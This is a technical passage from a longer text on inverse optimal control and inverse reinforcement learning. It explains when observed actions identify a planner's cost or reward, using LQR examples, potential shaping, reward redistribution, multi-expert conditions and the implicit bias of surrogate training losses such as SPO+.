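A planner with a horizon of one and a single state variable is enough to show how the dynamics hide part of the cost. Let x′ = x + u, and let the planner minimize

½qx′² + ½ru² + sx′ + tu.

Here s is a price on the next state and t is a price on the control. Setting the derivative to zero gives q(x + u) + ru + s + t = 0, so

u = −(qx + s + t)/(q + r).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by r shows that the action depends only on q/r and (s + t)/r. Observations at two different states determine both ratios, but nothing determines s and t separately. One more unit of control always produces one more unit of the next state, so a per-unit penalty on either has the same effect.

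With q = r = 1, the prices (s, t) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give u = −(x + 1)/2, at every state. Now suppose that the control becomes twice as strong, so that x′ = x + 2u. The action is then

u = −(2qx + 2s + t)/(4q + r).

At x = 0, the planner with (1, 0) chooses −0.4 and the planner with (0, 1) chooses −0.2. If (1, 0) is the true pair, the other planner's regret is 0.1. More observations under the old dynamics could not have distinguished the planners, because they chose the same action in every state.

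### What the first actions determine

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) analyzes the same problem for any number of states, controls and planning steps. The observer knows A, B and the horizon, and sees the state and the applied control at each time, but not the rest of each plan. The cost has quadratic terms with matrices Q and R, and linear terms with coefficient vectors s and t. The diagonal of R sums to 1, which removes the harmless ambiguity in the cost's overall scale.

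K observations of m controls contain Km numbers, so they cannot determine more than Km unknown parameters. The first action always has the form u = Mx + b, and the gain M and offset b together contain m(n + 1) numbers, so even unlimited data cannot determine more than m(n + 1) parameters. If the cost has no linear terms, b is zero and this limit falls to mn.

The one-step example fails this test because it has three unknowns after normalization (q, s and t) and the limit is two. The limit is restrictive for systems with few controls. A full Q has n(n + 1)/2 independent entries, so with one control, two or more states and no linear terms, first actions cannot determine Q, even when R is known. Restricting Q to a diagonal matrix reduces the unknowns to n, which meets the limit.

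Meeting both limits is necessary but not sufficient. For an exact test, Jin and colleagues treat the unseen part of each plan as another unknown. A cost belongs to the consistent set if, for every observation, some continuation of the observed first action satisfies the optimality conditions for the whole plan. The true cost is identifiable exactly when no other cost belongs to this set. The conditions are polynomial equations in the cost parameters and the unseen controls. If they have finitely many solutions, a numerical solver can list them. Otherwise, a continuum of costs fits the observations.

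When Q and R are known, the first action is Mx + L(s, t), where M is fixed and L is a matrix with m rows and n + m columns. Another pair of price vectors produces the same first actions if and only if L maps its difference from the true pair to zero. These differences form a space of at least n dimensions, so first actions never identify s and t together. In the one-step example, the differences are the multiples of (1, −1). If only s or only t is unknown, first actions identify it if and only if the corresponding columns of L are linearly independent.

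### When more observations add nothing

The form u = Mx + b also limits how much a long recording can reveal about the cost. If two costs produce the same actions at all the observed states, the difference between their first actions is an affine function of the state that is zero at each of those states. It is therefore zero on the states' affine hull, which is the line through two states, the plane through three that are not on a line, and so on. Jin and colleagues conclude that a new observation inside the hull cannot exclude any cost that fitted the earlier ones.

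For a system with two state variables, exact observations of the first action at three states that do not lie on a line give all the information about the cost that first actions can provide. If the cost has no linear terms, two observations are enough, as long as neither state is a multiple of the other. If only the linear terms are unknown, one observation is enough. Further observations only help average out noise, as do repeated observations of one corner in a linear program.

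The same argument shows that a wrong cost can make correct predictions. Every cost that fits the data predicts the expert's first action exactly throughout the hull. Outside it, the prediction error at a state x is at most

‖M − M∗‖ · d(x),

where M is the gain under the fitted cost, M∗ is the true gain and d(x) is the distance from x to the hull. In the one-step example, suppose the only observation is u = −½ at x = 0. The rules u = −(x + 1)/2 and u = −(3x + 2)/4 both fit, and each is optimal for some cost. Their gains differ by ¼, so at x = 2 the bound is ½. The actions there are −1.5 and −2, so the bound is exact in this case.

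An analyst does not know M∗ but can instead search the consistent set for the largest difference between two gains. The theorems assume that the dynamics and horizon stay the same and that states and controls are unconstrained. With constraints, the first action is affine only within regions where the same constraints bind, so observations in one region may not determine the action in another.

### Changing the horizon

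To see what happens under a different horizon, Jin and colleagues ran a simulation. The system has a position and a velocity, and one control. R was known and the cost had no linear terms, so the only unknown was

Q = [2, 0.25; 0.25, 0.8].

The expert planned ten steps ahead, and the learner saw eight state-action pairs from a single run. The learner fitted a cost to the first action of each plan. The planning problem was then re-solved with that cost at horizons of four and two, and the resulting actions were compared with the expert's at 1,000 unseen states. Two other methods were tested against the expert in the same way. Direct policy fitting estimates a gain from states to actions by least squares, without fitting a cost. The open-loop inverse method fits a cost but wrongly treats the eight actions as a single eight-step plan.

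| Mean action error | Horizon 4 | Horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred cost, re-solved | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Open-loop inverse method | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Direct policy fitting | 0.70 | 1.86 |

When the recorded actions were noisy, the inferred cost gave errors of 0.14 and 0.35, compared with 0.68 and 1.84 for direct policy fitting. The open-loop method's errors were close to those of the inferred cost, at 0.18 and 0.34.

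However, the inferred Q differed from the true matrix by 0.24, about 11% of the true matrix's size. The counting rule predicts this, because Q has three unknown entries and the gain has only two. At the training horizon, every cost that fits exactly would still give the right action everywhere, because the observed states span the plane. At shorter horizons, these costs can give different actions, so the errors in the table are not zero.

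The dynamics show which part of Q is hard to learn. In this system p′ = p + 0.2v + 0.02u and v′ = v + 0.2u, which gives

(p′ − 0.1v′)² − (p − 0.1v)² = 0.4pv.

A penalty on the product pv therefore cancels over an infinite horizon, as the extra term did for the cart. The off-diagonal entry of Q is such a penalty, so it does not affect the infinite-horizon feedback, and its effect is probably small at a horizon of ten. The effect is large at a horizon of one, where the control per unit of position is −1.06 with the true entry of 0.25 and −0.48 with an entry of zero.

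A wrong cost can thus predict well if its errors lie mostly in directions that have little effect on the planner's solution. In this experiment, re-solving also used the true dynamics, the true R and the new horizon, while the directly fitted gain could not respond to a change of horizon. The comparison is good evidence for keeping the planner when the horizon changes, but it does not test an inferred cost when the dynamics change or the learner's model of them is wrong.

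Assuming that some cost explains the behavior can also help when data are scarce. Palan and colleagues fitted feedback laws to noisy demonstrations while requiring each law to be optimal for some quadratic cost. On random systems with four states and two controls, ordinary policy fitting sometimes produced controllers with infinite cost, and the constrained method never did. They use the cost to obtain a stable controller and do not expect to recover the true one. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) similarly sets identifiability aside for nonlinear systems, noting that doing nothing is optimal for both u² and u⁴. It argues that a policy based on the cost's known structure is more robust in unfamiliar states than direct imitation. *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021) warns that requiring the fitted policy to be optimal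 for some quadratic cost can bias it if the expert is not optimal.

### Whole plans and unknown dynamics

Much of the ambiguity comes from observing only the first action of each plan. A controller that plans once for a fixed period and carries out the whole plan changes its gain as the end of that period approaches, and each new gain adds equations that the same cost must satisfy. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018) gives sufficient conditions for complete trajectories of this kind to determine a unique cost. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the question to an unknown R in continuous time and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for unique recovery from the full history of the gain.

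A controller that replans with the same horizon at every step always applies the first gain of its plan, so its gain is constant. This also makes it hard to separate the dynamics from the controller. If the observed control is always u = −x/2 and the next state is always x/2, then x′ = x + u and x′ = 1.5x + 2u both fit. If the gain varies over time, the data can distinguish these models. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (Yu, Ni and Jiang, 2026) proves that enough variation lets an observer recover A, B and the cost together.

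Their theorem requires a sufficiently varied set of starting states, a fixed scale for R, and a penalty on the final state that is a known multiple of Q. Without the last assumption, the cart's cost would still be ambiguous. Over a finite horizon, the extra cost a(p′² − p²) leaves a penalty on the final position, which changes the plan, but a freely chosen final penalty could cancel it. Yu and colleagues also give numerical indices of how informative the trajectories are. As an index approaches zero, small measurement errors can cause large errors in the recovered parameters.

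An analyst can read a trained layer's entire plan from the solver. This allows training on whole plans when the expert is itself a controller in a simulation, but it does not help recover the objective of an expert whose plans nobody recorded.

### Experiments with learned control layers

*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* compared whole plans in its linear-quadratic imitation experiment. The system had three states and three controls, the horizon was five steps, and each control had to stay between −1 and 1. Training adjusted only A and B, with the cost fixed at the identity matrix, so the four successful runs described earlier provide no evidence about whether training can recover a cost.

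Training on whole plans probably helped. A and B together have 18 entries. Away from the control limits, the first action depends on the state through only nine numbers, while the five planned controls depend on it through 45. In the same paper's pendulum and cart-pole experiments, which did learn costs, the training loss also covered the whole planned sequence of controls. Learning the cost weights and the goal state together was unstable, so training alternated between them every ten epochs.

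In *Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control*, East, Gallieri and colleagues (2020) learned the cost matrices Q and R in a linear-quadratic setting. Their expert controlled a simulated line of ten vehicles, with 18 state variables and ten controls, and had to keep the vehicles a safe distance apart. The learner was given the dynamics and started from random diagonal cost matrices. Training on the expert's planned controls generally reduced the imitation loss, though only to a local minimum, but the error in the cost matrices did not generally converge. In the test run, the learned controllers at all four prediction horizons still kept the safe distances and brought the vehicles to the correct spacing.

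East and colleagues explain that a manifold of Q and R gives the same decisions, so a growing cost error need not mean that the learned cost is wrong. Part of this manifold is harmless rescaling, which their error measure counts as error because they learned both matrices without fixing their overall scale. The diagonal matrices have only 28 entries, far below the counting limit of 180 for the first-action gain, so a cost restricted to them might even have been identifiable up to scale. The experiment does not separate harmless rescaling from local minima or from differences that would matter under new dynamics. Normalizing the matrices before comparing them would have been a first step.

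The learner's horizon can also make its cost differ from the expert's. *ZipMPC* (2025) uses this difference to save computation. A network computes a cost from the current context, and a controller with a short horizon uses that cost to imitate one with a much longer horizon. The learned cost has to make up for the steps that the short plan leaves out. In the cart example, under the true cost p² + u², a planner that looks one step ahead never acts, because its control cannot change the next position. To imitate an expert with a long horizon, it needs a cost that includes velocity. An analyst who took this for the expert's cost would wrongly conclude that the expert cared about speed for its own sake.

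## Planning layers with a learned reward

A planning layer works with a set of states, actions whose outcomes can be random, and a learned reward. For example, a network might first estimate how good or bad it is to cross each cell of a map, then use a planning layer to find a route. The learned reward is ambiguous in the same way as the cart's cost, because it can contain an extra term that cancels over time. Random outcomes add a second ambiguity.

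Inferring a reward from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning, a problem that Ng and Russell formally introduced in 2000.

### Rewards, values and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process. An agent in state s takes action a, moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a) and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). The probabilities T are the dynamics. The agent wants to maximize the expected value of

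R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

To find the best policy, a planner computes Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

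The sum runs over the possible next states. Value iteration can solve these equations by starting from a guess for V and applying them repeatedly. In a planning layer, the inner objective is the expected total reward, the decision is the policy, and the dynamics are part of the context.

An exact planner chooses an action with the highest Q, so its decision jumps between actions as the reward changes, like the solution of a linear program. A softmax planner chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), so its choice probabilities change smoothly with the reward. The temperature λ sets how random the choice is. In the maximum-entropy version of this planner, V also includes a bonus for the randomness of later choices.

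### Potential shaping

Suppose an agent can travel to a goal directly, for a reward of 5, or through a stopover, for no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. If we add 90 to the reward for entering the stopover and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it, the agent should still go directly. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 100 = 90 and cancels the bonus.

This is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state that is zero wherever the process ends, and let

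R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, Φ is 100 at the stopover and zero elsewhere. Along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every later potential appears twice with opposite signs, and the term left over after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore changes the total by the same amount for every policy that starts from s₀, so the same policies remain optimal. It also lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between the actions' Q-values, so they do not change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove this for the maximum-entropy version too.

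The derivation holds for any transition probabilities, so potential shaping remains harmless when the dynamics change. However, it assumes a particular discount factor. If γ falls to 0.8, the penalty for leaving the stopover counts for 80, and the detour appears to be worth 10. A layer with the shaped reward then takes the detour and earns nothing instead of 5. Even a fall to 0.89 has this effect if the potential at the stopover is 1,000, because the bonus is then 900 and the penalty counts for 890.

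Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the behavior does not distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, then a reward inferred from that behavior is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under any other discount factor. The only exception is a process in which actions never affect the next state.

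A shorter planning horizon also breaks the cancellation, as it did for the cart. When value iteration starts from V = 0, each repetition extends the horizon by one step, so a reward learned with fifty repetitions may give different decisions with ten.

### Redistribution over next states

When outcomes are random, a change to the reward can preserve the best action under the original dynamics but not under others. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action with reward 4 and a risky action that leads to A or B with equal chance. If the reward is 10 for reaching A and 0 for reaching B, the risky action is worth 5 on average, so it is the better choice. Swapping the two rewards leaves that average unchanged.

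Skalse and colleagues call a change of this kind S′-redistribution. It can alter the rewards for individual next states in any way that preserves the expected reward of every action in every state:

Σ T(s′ | s, a) R′(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′).

Q depends on the reward only through this average, so redistribution changes neither Q nor any policy that a planner computes from Q. At a temperature of 1, a softmax planner takes the risky action 73% of the time under both rewards.

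Now let B become 90% likely. The risky action is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 under (10, 0) and 0.9 × 10 = 9 under (0, 10). If the true reward is (10, 0), a layer that learned (0, 10) takes the risky action and earns 1 instead of 4. If the true reward is (0, 10), a layer that learned (10, 0) takes the safe action and earns 4 instead of 9.

Letting the reward depend only on the state and action prevents redistribution, because the reward then has no next-state entries to vary. But as Skalse and colleagues point out, this assumes that the true reward has that form. In the example, the layer would store a single number, 5, for the risky action. It would still use that number after B became 90% likely, and would again earn 1 instead of 4.

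Attaching the rewards to A and B themselves, so that the agent collects 10 on leaving A and nothing on leaving B, does not help. Shaping with Φ(A) = 10 and Φ(B) = −10 swaps these rewards. While A and B are equally likely, the two potentials average to zero, so the reward for the risky action stays the same. When B becomes 90% likely, the reward for the risky action would have to change by 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10) = −7.2 to keep the swap harmless. A reward that depends only on the state and action cannot change with the dynamics, so shaping it is harmless only under the dynamics in which the layer learned it.

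### What each kind of data leaves open

The ambiguity left in the reward depends on what the training data record. Skalse and colleagues determine this ambiguity for several kinds of data, assuming unlimited amounts of each. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a fragment is a finite piece of one.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Any change to impossible transitions |
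| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; any change to unreachable transitions |
| Softmax policy | All shaping and redistribution |
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

The last row includes many more rewards than the row above it. In the risky-action example, if the safe action is known to have a reward of 4, the softmax frequency of 73% implies that the rewards for A and B add up to 10. Knowing that the risky action is the only optimal one implies only that they add up to more than 8.

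The table assumes that the data include every optimal action. If an expert might have left out some equally good actions, the zero reward fits any behavior, just as it fit any decision in the one-shot problems. Demonstrations also leave out states that an optimal expert never visits. The rewards in those states can vary widely, as long as visiting them does not become worthwhile. A softmax expert takes every action with some probability, so it eventually visits every reachable state.

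Even if we know every optimal action, we may not know which action is second best. Suppose three actions have rewards of 5, 4 and 0 under one reward function and 5, 0 and 4 under another. The first action is optimal under both. If a new constraint rules it out, the two reward functions lead to different choices. Skalse and Abate show that optimal policies leave this kind of ambiguity in every process except those with one state and two actions. Softmax policies determine the full ranking of policies, but only for the same dynamics and discount factor.

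Comparisons can reveal what behavior hides. In these data, a person sees two pieces of behavior and says which is better. The usual model of noise makes the log-odds of preferring one of them proportional to the difference in total reward. If the constant of proportionality β is known, an analyst can compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose reward is zero, and read off

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)),

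where p is the probability of preferring the transition. With β = 0.1 and the rewards (10, 0), people prefer reaching A to nothing 73% of the time and are indifferent between reaching B and nothing. The reversed rewards would reverse these answers. Two comparisons can thus settle a question that no amount of behavior under the old dynamics could.

Perfectly reliable comparisons are less informative than noisy ones because they show only which option is better, not by how much. They would rank reaching A above the safe action and the safe action above reaching B, whether the reward for A is 10 or 5. The risky action is worth 5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so a layer trained on these comparisons could make the wrong choice even under the original dynamics. The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the noise following the assumed formula.

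### The transfer lemma

In the risky-action example, the learned reward could be very wrong under the new dynamics, and Skalse and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how wrong it can be. For any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any target value for each state and action, some redistribution of the true reward is harmless under the old dynamics but gives expected rewards under the new dynamics equal to the target values, for every state and action whose transition probabilities changed.

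For each state and action separately, the proof sets up two linear equations whose unknowns are the rewards for the possible next states. One equation keeps the average reward under the old probabilities the same, and the other makes the average under the new probabilities equal to the target. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

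For the risky action, the equations are

0.5r_A + 0.5r_B = 5 and 0.1r_A + 0.9r_B = L,

where L is the target. Their solution is r_B = (L − 1)/0.8 and r_A = 10 − r_B. To make the risky action appear to be worth 100 under the new dynamics, we can use rewards of −113.75 for A and 123.75 for B. Under the old dynamics, they average 5, as before.

Skalse and Abate describe a grid in which the agent can slip. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to end up one cell to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, and it slips similarly when moving in other directions. Suppose one reward gives 1 for arriving in any of the three cells on the right and −1 for any of the three on the left. Another gives −1 for the cell directly to the right and 2 for each of the two diagonal cells on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give an average of 1 for trying to move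 right, −1 for trying to move left and 0 for trying to move up or down. If the agent stops slipping, moving right is still best under the first reward, but moving left is best under the second.

They also show that the change in the dynamics can be arbitrarily small and affect only one state. Their distance between two rewards ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how differently the rewards rank policies. After any change in the dynamics, rewards that fit the old behavior can be at distance 1. The result covers every policy computed from Q, whether the planner is exact or softmax.

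However, a small shift can cause a large error only if the rewards can be very large. If B becomes 50.1% likely instead of 90%, the apparent value of the risky action is 4.99 + 0.002r_B, which reaches 100 only if r_B is 47,505. If both rewards must lie between 0 and 10, the value stays between 4.99 and 5.01, and every reward that fits gives the right decision. A bound on the reward, from prior knowledge or the architecture, therefore gives some protection against small shifts, but less against large ones, since with B at 90% the same bound allows any value from 1 to 9.

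### What softmax behavior identifies

Positive results are available for rewards that depend only on the state and action, written r(s, a), when the expert is a maximum-entropy softmax planner with a known temperature. For such an expert,

λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Substituting the equation for Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

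The policy, dynamics, discount factor and temperature are known, so the only unknowns on the right are the values V(s). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that any choice of these values gives a reward that explains the policy. In a process with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each state, and these correspond to shaping.

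A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics can remove most of this freedom. The formula must give the same r(s, a) for both experts, which provides 400 equations for 200 unknown values. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding the same constant to every reward, including those in states where the task has ended, changes no policy. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives a test for whether any other freedom remains. The test places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side for each action a, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ contain the two experts' transition probabilities under that action, and then stacks these pairs for all the actions. The two experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

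The same method recovers the risky action's reward, even though that reward depends on the next state. The safe action's reward is known to be 4. When A and B are equally likely, the expert takes the risky action 73% of the time, so its expected reward is 5. When B is 90% likely, the expert takes it about 5% of the time, so its expected reward is 1. The equations 0.5r_A + 0.5r_B = 5 and 0.1r_A + 0.9r_B = 1 have only one solution, r_A = 10 and r_B = 0.

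Observing experts with the same dynamics but different discount factors can also identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that this works if the stacked differences between the transition matrices for different actions have rank |S| − 1. A result of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch implies that, under the same condition, observing one expert is enough to identify a reward that does not depend on the action.

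But if the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather, no number of experts can identify the reward. Extra reward on sunny days adds the same expected total to every policy, so it does not affect behavior. Rolland and colleagues use this case to argue that full identification is often too strong a requirement. They also give a condition under which a reward that fits two experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment. The extra reward for sunshine would matter only if a new action let the agent influence the weather.

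All of this depends on the expert being a softmax planner. Skalse and Abate examine what happens when the assumed model of the expert is wrong. If the goal is to learn the correct ranking of policies, the softmax models are robust to a wrong temperature but to no other error. If the goal is just to learn the correct optimal policies, the softmax model without the entropy bonus requires only that the expert take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The model of a perfectly optimal expert is not robust to any error by either standard.

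### Experts under similar dynamics

The rank test is pass/fail, and a pass can be misleading when the two experts' dynamics are similar. Suppose the second expert faces the risky choice with B at 51% instead of 90%. The two equations still have only one solution, so the two experts still identify the reward in principle. But the second expert now takes the risky action 71.1% of the time under the true reward (10, 0) and would take it 75.0% of the time under the reversed reward (0, 10), so a sampling error of four percentage points is enough to confuse the two. With B at 90%, the corresponding frequencies are 5% and 99%.

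*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this can happen in a process with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, whatever the action. The temperature is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

The first expert moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 at every step, whatever it does, so it chooses its actions at random. The second expert moves to state 0 with probability 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β. Its actions have almost no effect, so it chooses almost at random. If the learner recovers the true reward with its sign reversed, the first expert is exactly optimal under this reward, and the second falls short of optimal by at most an amount proportional to β. The rank condition holds for every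 β above zero.

In a new environment, state 1 is permanent, and an agent in state 0 can choose to stay there or move to state 1. Under the true reward, a softmax planner in state 0 moves to state 1 about 79% of the time. Under the reversed reward, it stays in state 0 about 96% of the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report an average loss of about 4.81, measured by the true reward plus the entropy bonus. (The formula printed in the paper puts the choice in state 1, but its reported loss matches the environment described here. The printed version would give a loss of about 1.1.)

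One proposal is to replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. For each expert, the reward changes that leave its policy the same form a subspace, made up of all functions of the form V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′). The rank condition holds if the two experts' subspaces share only the constants. But the subspaces may still be nearly parallel, in which case a large change to the reward can leave both experts' policies almost the same. Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is always zero here because both subspaces contain the constants, so the relevant angle is the second, θ₂.

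If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then planning with that reward under any other dynamics loses at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

The constants η and σ depend on the size of the problem, the discount factor and the kind of randomness in the policies. When θ₂ is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large. In the two-state example, sin θ₂ is at most proportional to β, so the bound is weak when β is small.

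The bound shows how the experts' similarity matters, but it is often too loose to estimate the loss. For a softmax planner, the constants include the factor |A|^(2+H) exp(2RH/λ), where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest absolute reward and H = 1/(1 − γ). With two actions, R = λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the bound covers the worst case and that a different form of randomness, based on Tsallis entropy, avoids the exponential growth with H.

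The angle is still useful for comparing possible pairs of experts. In their experiments on a windy grid, one expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind. With stronger wind, the angle between the two sets of dynamics increased and the learned reward transferred better, both to a south wind and to an environment in which the actions had been shifted. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) go further and let the learner choose the dynamics under which the expert acts.

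Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound the loss under new dynamics for rewards learned from a single expert. This loss is small if the expert is close enough to optimal under the learned reward and the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics is small. The bound also grows with the square of the largest distance between two allowed rewards. The transfer lemma sets no limit on that distance, so the bound is consistent with the lemma's result that an arbitrarily small change can be disastrous.

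### Layers that plan exactly

The negative results apply to both exact and softmax planners. Potential shaping under the training discount factor and redistribution under the training dynamics affect neither planner, so the transfer lemma applies to both.

Most of the positive results, however, need softmax planning. The formula for r(s, a) contains the logarithm of every action's probability, which is undefined for the actions that an exact planner does not take, because their probability is zero. An exact planner's choices give only inequalities on the reward. Exact planning is a linear program in the discounted frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state, so the set of rewards that fit is a normal cone, as it was for other linear programs. The shaping directions are perpendicular to every difference between feasible frequencies, so they belong to every such cone.

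A second environment can still rule out some rewards. In the risky-action example, an exact planner with the reward (10, 0) takes the risky action when A and B are equally likely and the safe action when B is 90% likely. These choices require r_A + r_B ≥ 8 and 0.1r_A + 0.9r_B ≤ 4, which excludes the reversed reward (0, 10). But if r_B is zero, r_A can be anything from 8 to 40. A layer that learned (20, 0) would take the risky action when B is 70% likely, because its expected value under the learned reward is 6. Its true expected value is 3, which is 1 less than the safe action's.

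Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that only part of their argument holds for exact planners. Acting on a learned reward still causes only a small loss if that reward is close to the true one, apart from shaping. But the expert's near-optimality under the learned reward no longer guarantees that the two rewards are close. They expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain without restricting the possible rewards or making specific assumptions about which rewards fit.

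Using a softmax planner in the layer does not solve the problem if the expert was an exact planner. Suppose the expert always takes the risky action. The probability that the layer assigns to this action approaches 1 as r_A + r_B increases, but no finite reward makes it exactly 1. Maximizing the likelihood of the expert's actions therefore pushes the sum of the rewards upward throughout training, and its final size provides no information about the expert's reward. To apply the softmax results, an analyst needs evidence that the expert's choices were random in the way the model assumes, for example that mistakes were rarer when they would lose more reward.

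## Which fitting objective training selects

In most projects, training rather than a person determines which objective in the consistent set the layer learns. Training changes the inner objective until the loss stops falling, and the layer keeps the objective it has at that point. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to end at some of the equally good solutions rather than others. For an optimization layer, it depends on the starting values, the step size, the training loss, the smoothing of the solver, the optimizer and how the network stores its parameters. An analyst who knows these details can sometimes work out which features of a learned objective come from the data and which come from the procedure.

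### The starting point

In the two-activity example, let w = (3, 2) be the true weights and ŵ the layer's weights. The training target is the decision (2, 2), and ŵ fits whenever ŵ₂/ŵ₁ lies between ½ and 2. Suppose training uses the rule

ŵ ← ŵ + 0.5 (target − decision),

which raises the weight of an activity that the layer does too little of and lowers the weight of one that it does too much of.

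When training starts from ŵ = (1, 3), the layer outputs (0, 3). The target minus the decision is (2, −1), so the weights move to (2, 2.5). The layer now outputs (2, 2), the correction is zero, and training stops. When training starts from (3, 1), the layer outputs (3, 0), the weights move to (2.5, 2), and training stops there too. Both layers fit the data perfectly, but they rank the activities in opposite orders.

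In these two runs, each layer kept the ranking it started with. With a step size of 1 instead of 0.5, each layer reverses its ranking. The layer that starts at (1, 3) ends at (3, 2), which happens to be the true weight vector. The layer that starts at (3, 1), which ranks the activities correctly, ends at (2, 3). With very small steps, a layer stops almost as soon as it enters the consistent set. From (1, 3), it ends near (1.4, 2.8), the point in the set closest to its start, where (2, 2) is barely better than (0, 3).

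Training never changes the weights of a layer that starts inside the consistent set. The cone covers 41% of the positive directions, so if starting directions are drawn uniformly from these, 41% of runs return their random starting weights as the learned objective.

### What the loss accepts

This rule is gradient descent on a training loss called the self-contrastive loss. With x∗(ŵ) for the layer's decision and x̄ for the target, the loss is

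L = ŵ·x∗(ŵ) − ŵ·x̄.

The loss measures how much better the layer's decision is than the target under the layer's own weights. If we treat the decision as a constant, as we must when the solver is not differentiable, the gradient is x∗(ŵ) − x̄. This is zero exactly when the layer outputs the target, so the loss does not distinguish between weights in the consistent set.

The SPO+ loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas, a convex upper bound on regret, is more demanding. It requires the true weights, so it is available in decision-focused learning but not in imitation. It solves the problem with the weights 2ŵ − w instead of ŵ:

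L = (2ŵ − w)·x∗(2ŵ − w) − (2ŵ − w)·x̄.

The gradient is 2[x∗(2ŵ − w) − x̄], which is zero when the target is the best decision under 2ŵ − w. This means that (2ŵ − w)·(x̄ − x) ≥ 0 for every feasible x, or

ŵ·(x̄ − x) ≥ ½ w·(x̄ − x).

The layer's weights must therefore favor the target over every alternative by at least half the true difference in value.

Under the true weights, the target (2, 2) is worth 10, (3, 0) is worth 9 and (0, 3) is worth 6. SPO+ thus requires a margin of at least 0.5 over (3, 0) and at least 2 over (0, 3). The self-contrastive loss stopped at the weights (2, 2.5), which give a margin of only 1.5 over (0, 3), so SPO+ takes another step of the same length and stops at (3, 2). The weights (2.5, 2) satisfy both requirements. SPO+ therefore finds the right ranking from both original starts.

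But SPO+ does not guarantee the right ranking. From (1.6, 3.4), a step of the same length leads to (2.6, 2.9), where the target is worth 11, (3, 0) is worth 7.8 and (0, 3) is worth 8.7. These margins are large enough for training to stop, so the second activity stays ranked higher even though the loss used the true weights throughout.

The margin requirement also depends on scale. The weights (2, 3) fail it, with a margin of 1 over (0, 3), but (6, 9) pass with a margin of 3, even though both rank solutions identically. Any direction strictly inside the cone passes if the weights are long enough, so SPO+ excludes such directions only when something limits their length.

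In their 2025 paper on surrogate losses, Mandi and colleagues prove two theorems about the points where these gradients vanish, for problems where the true decision is the only optimal one. First, at any such point, for either loss, the true decision is optimal under the predicted costs. Second, SPO+ is at least as robust as the self-contrastive loss in the worst case. Robustness here is the smallest change in the predicted costs that would make the true decision suboptimal, and the worst case is the zero-gradient point where that change is smallest.

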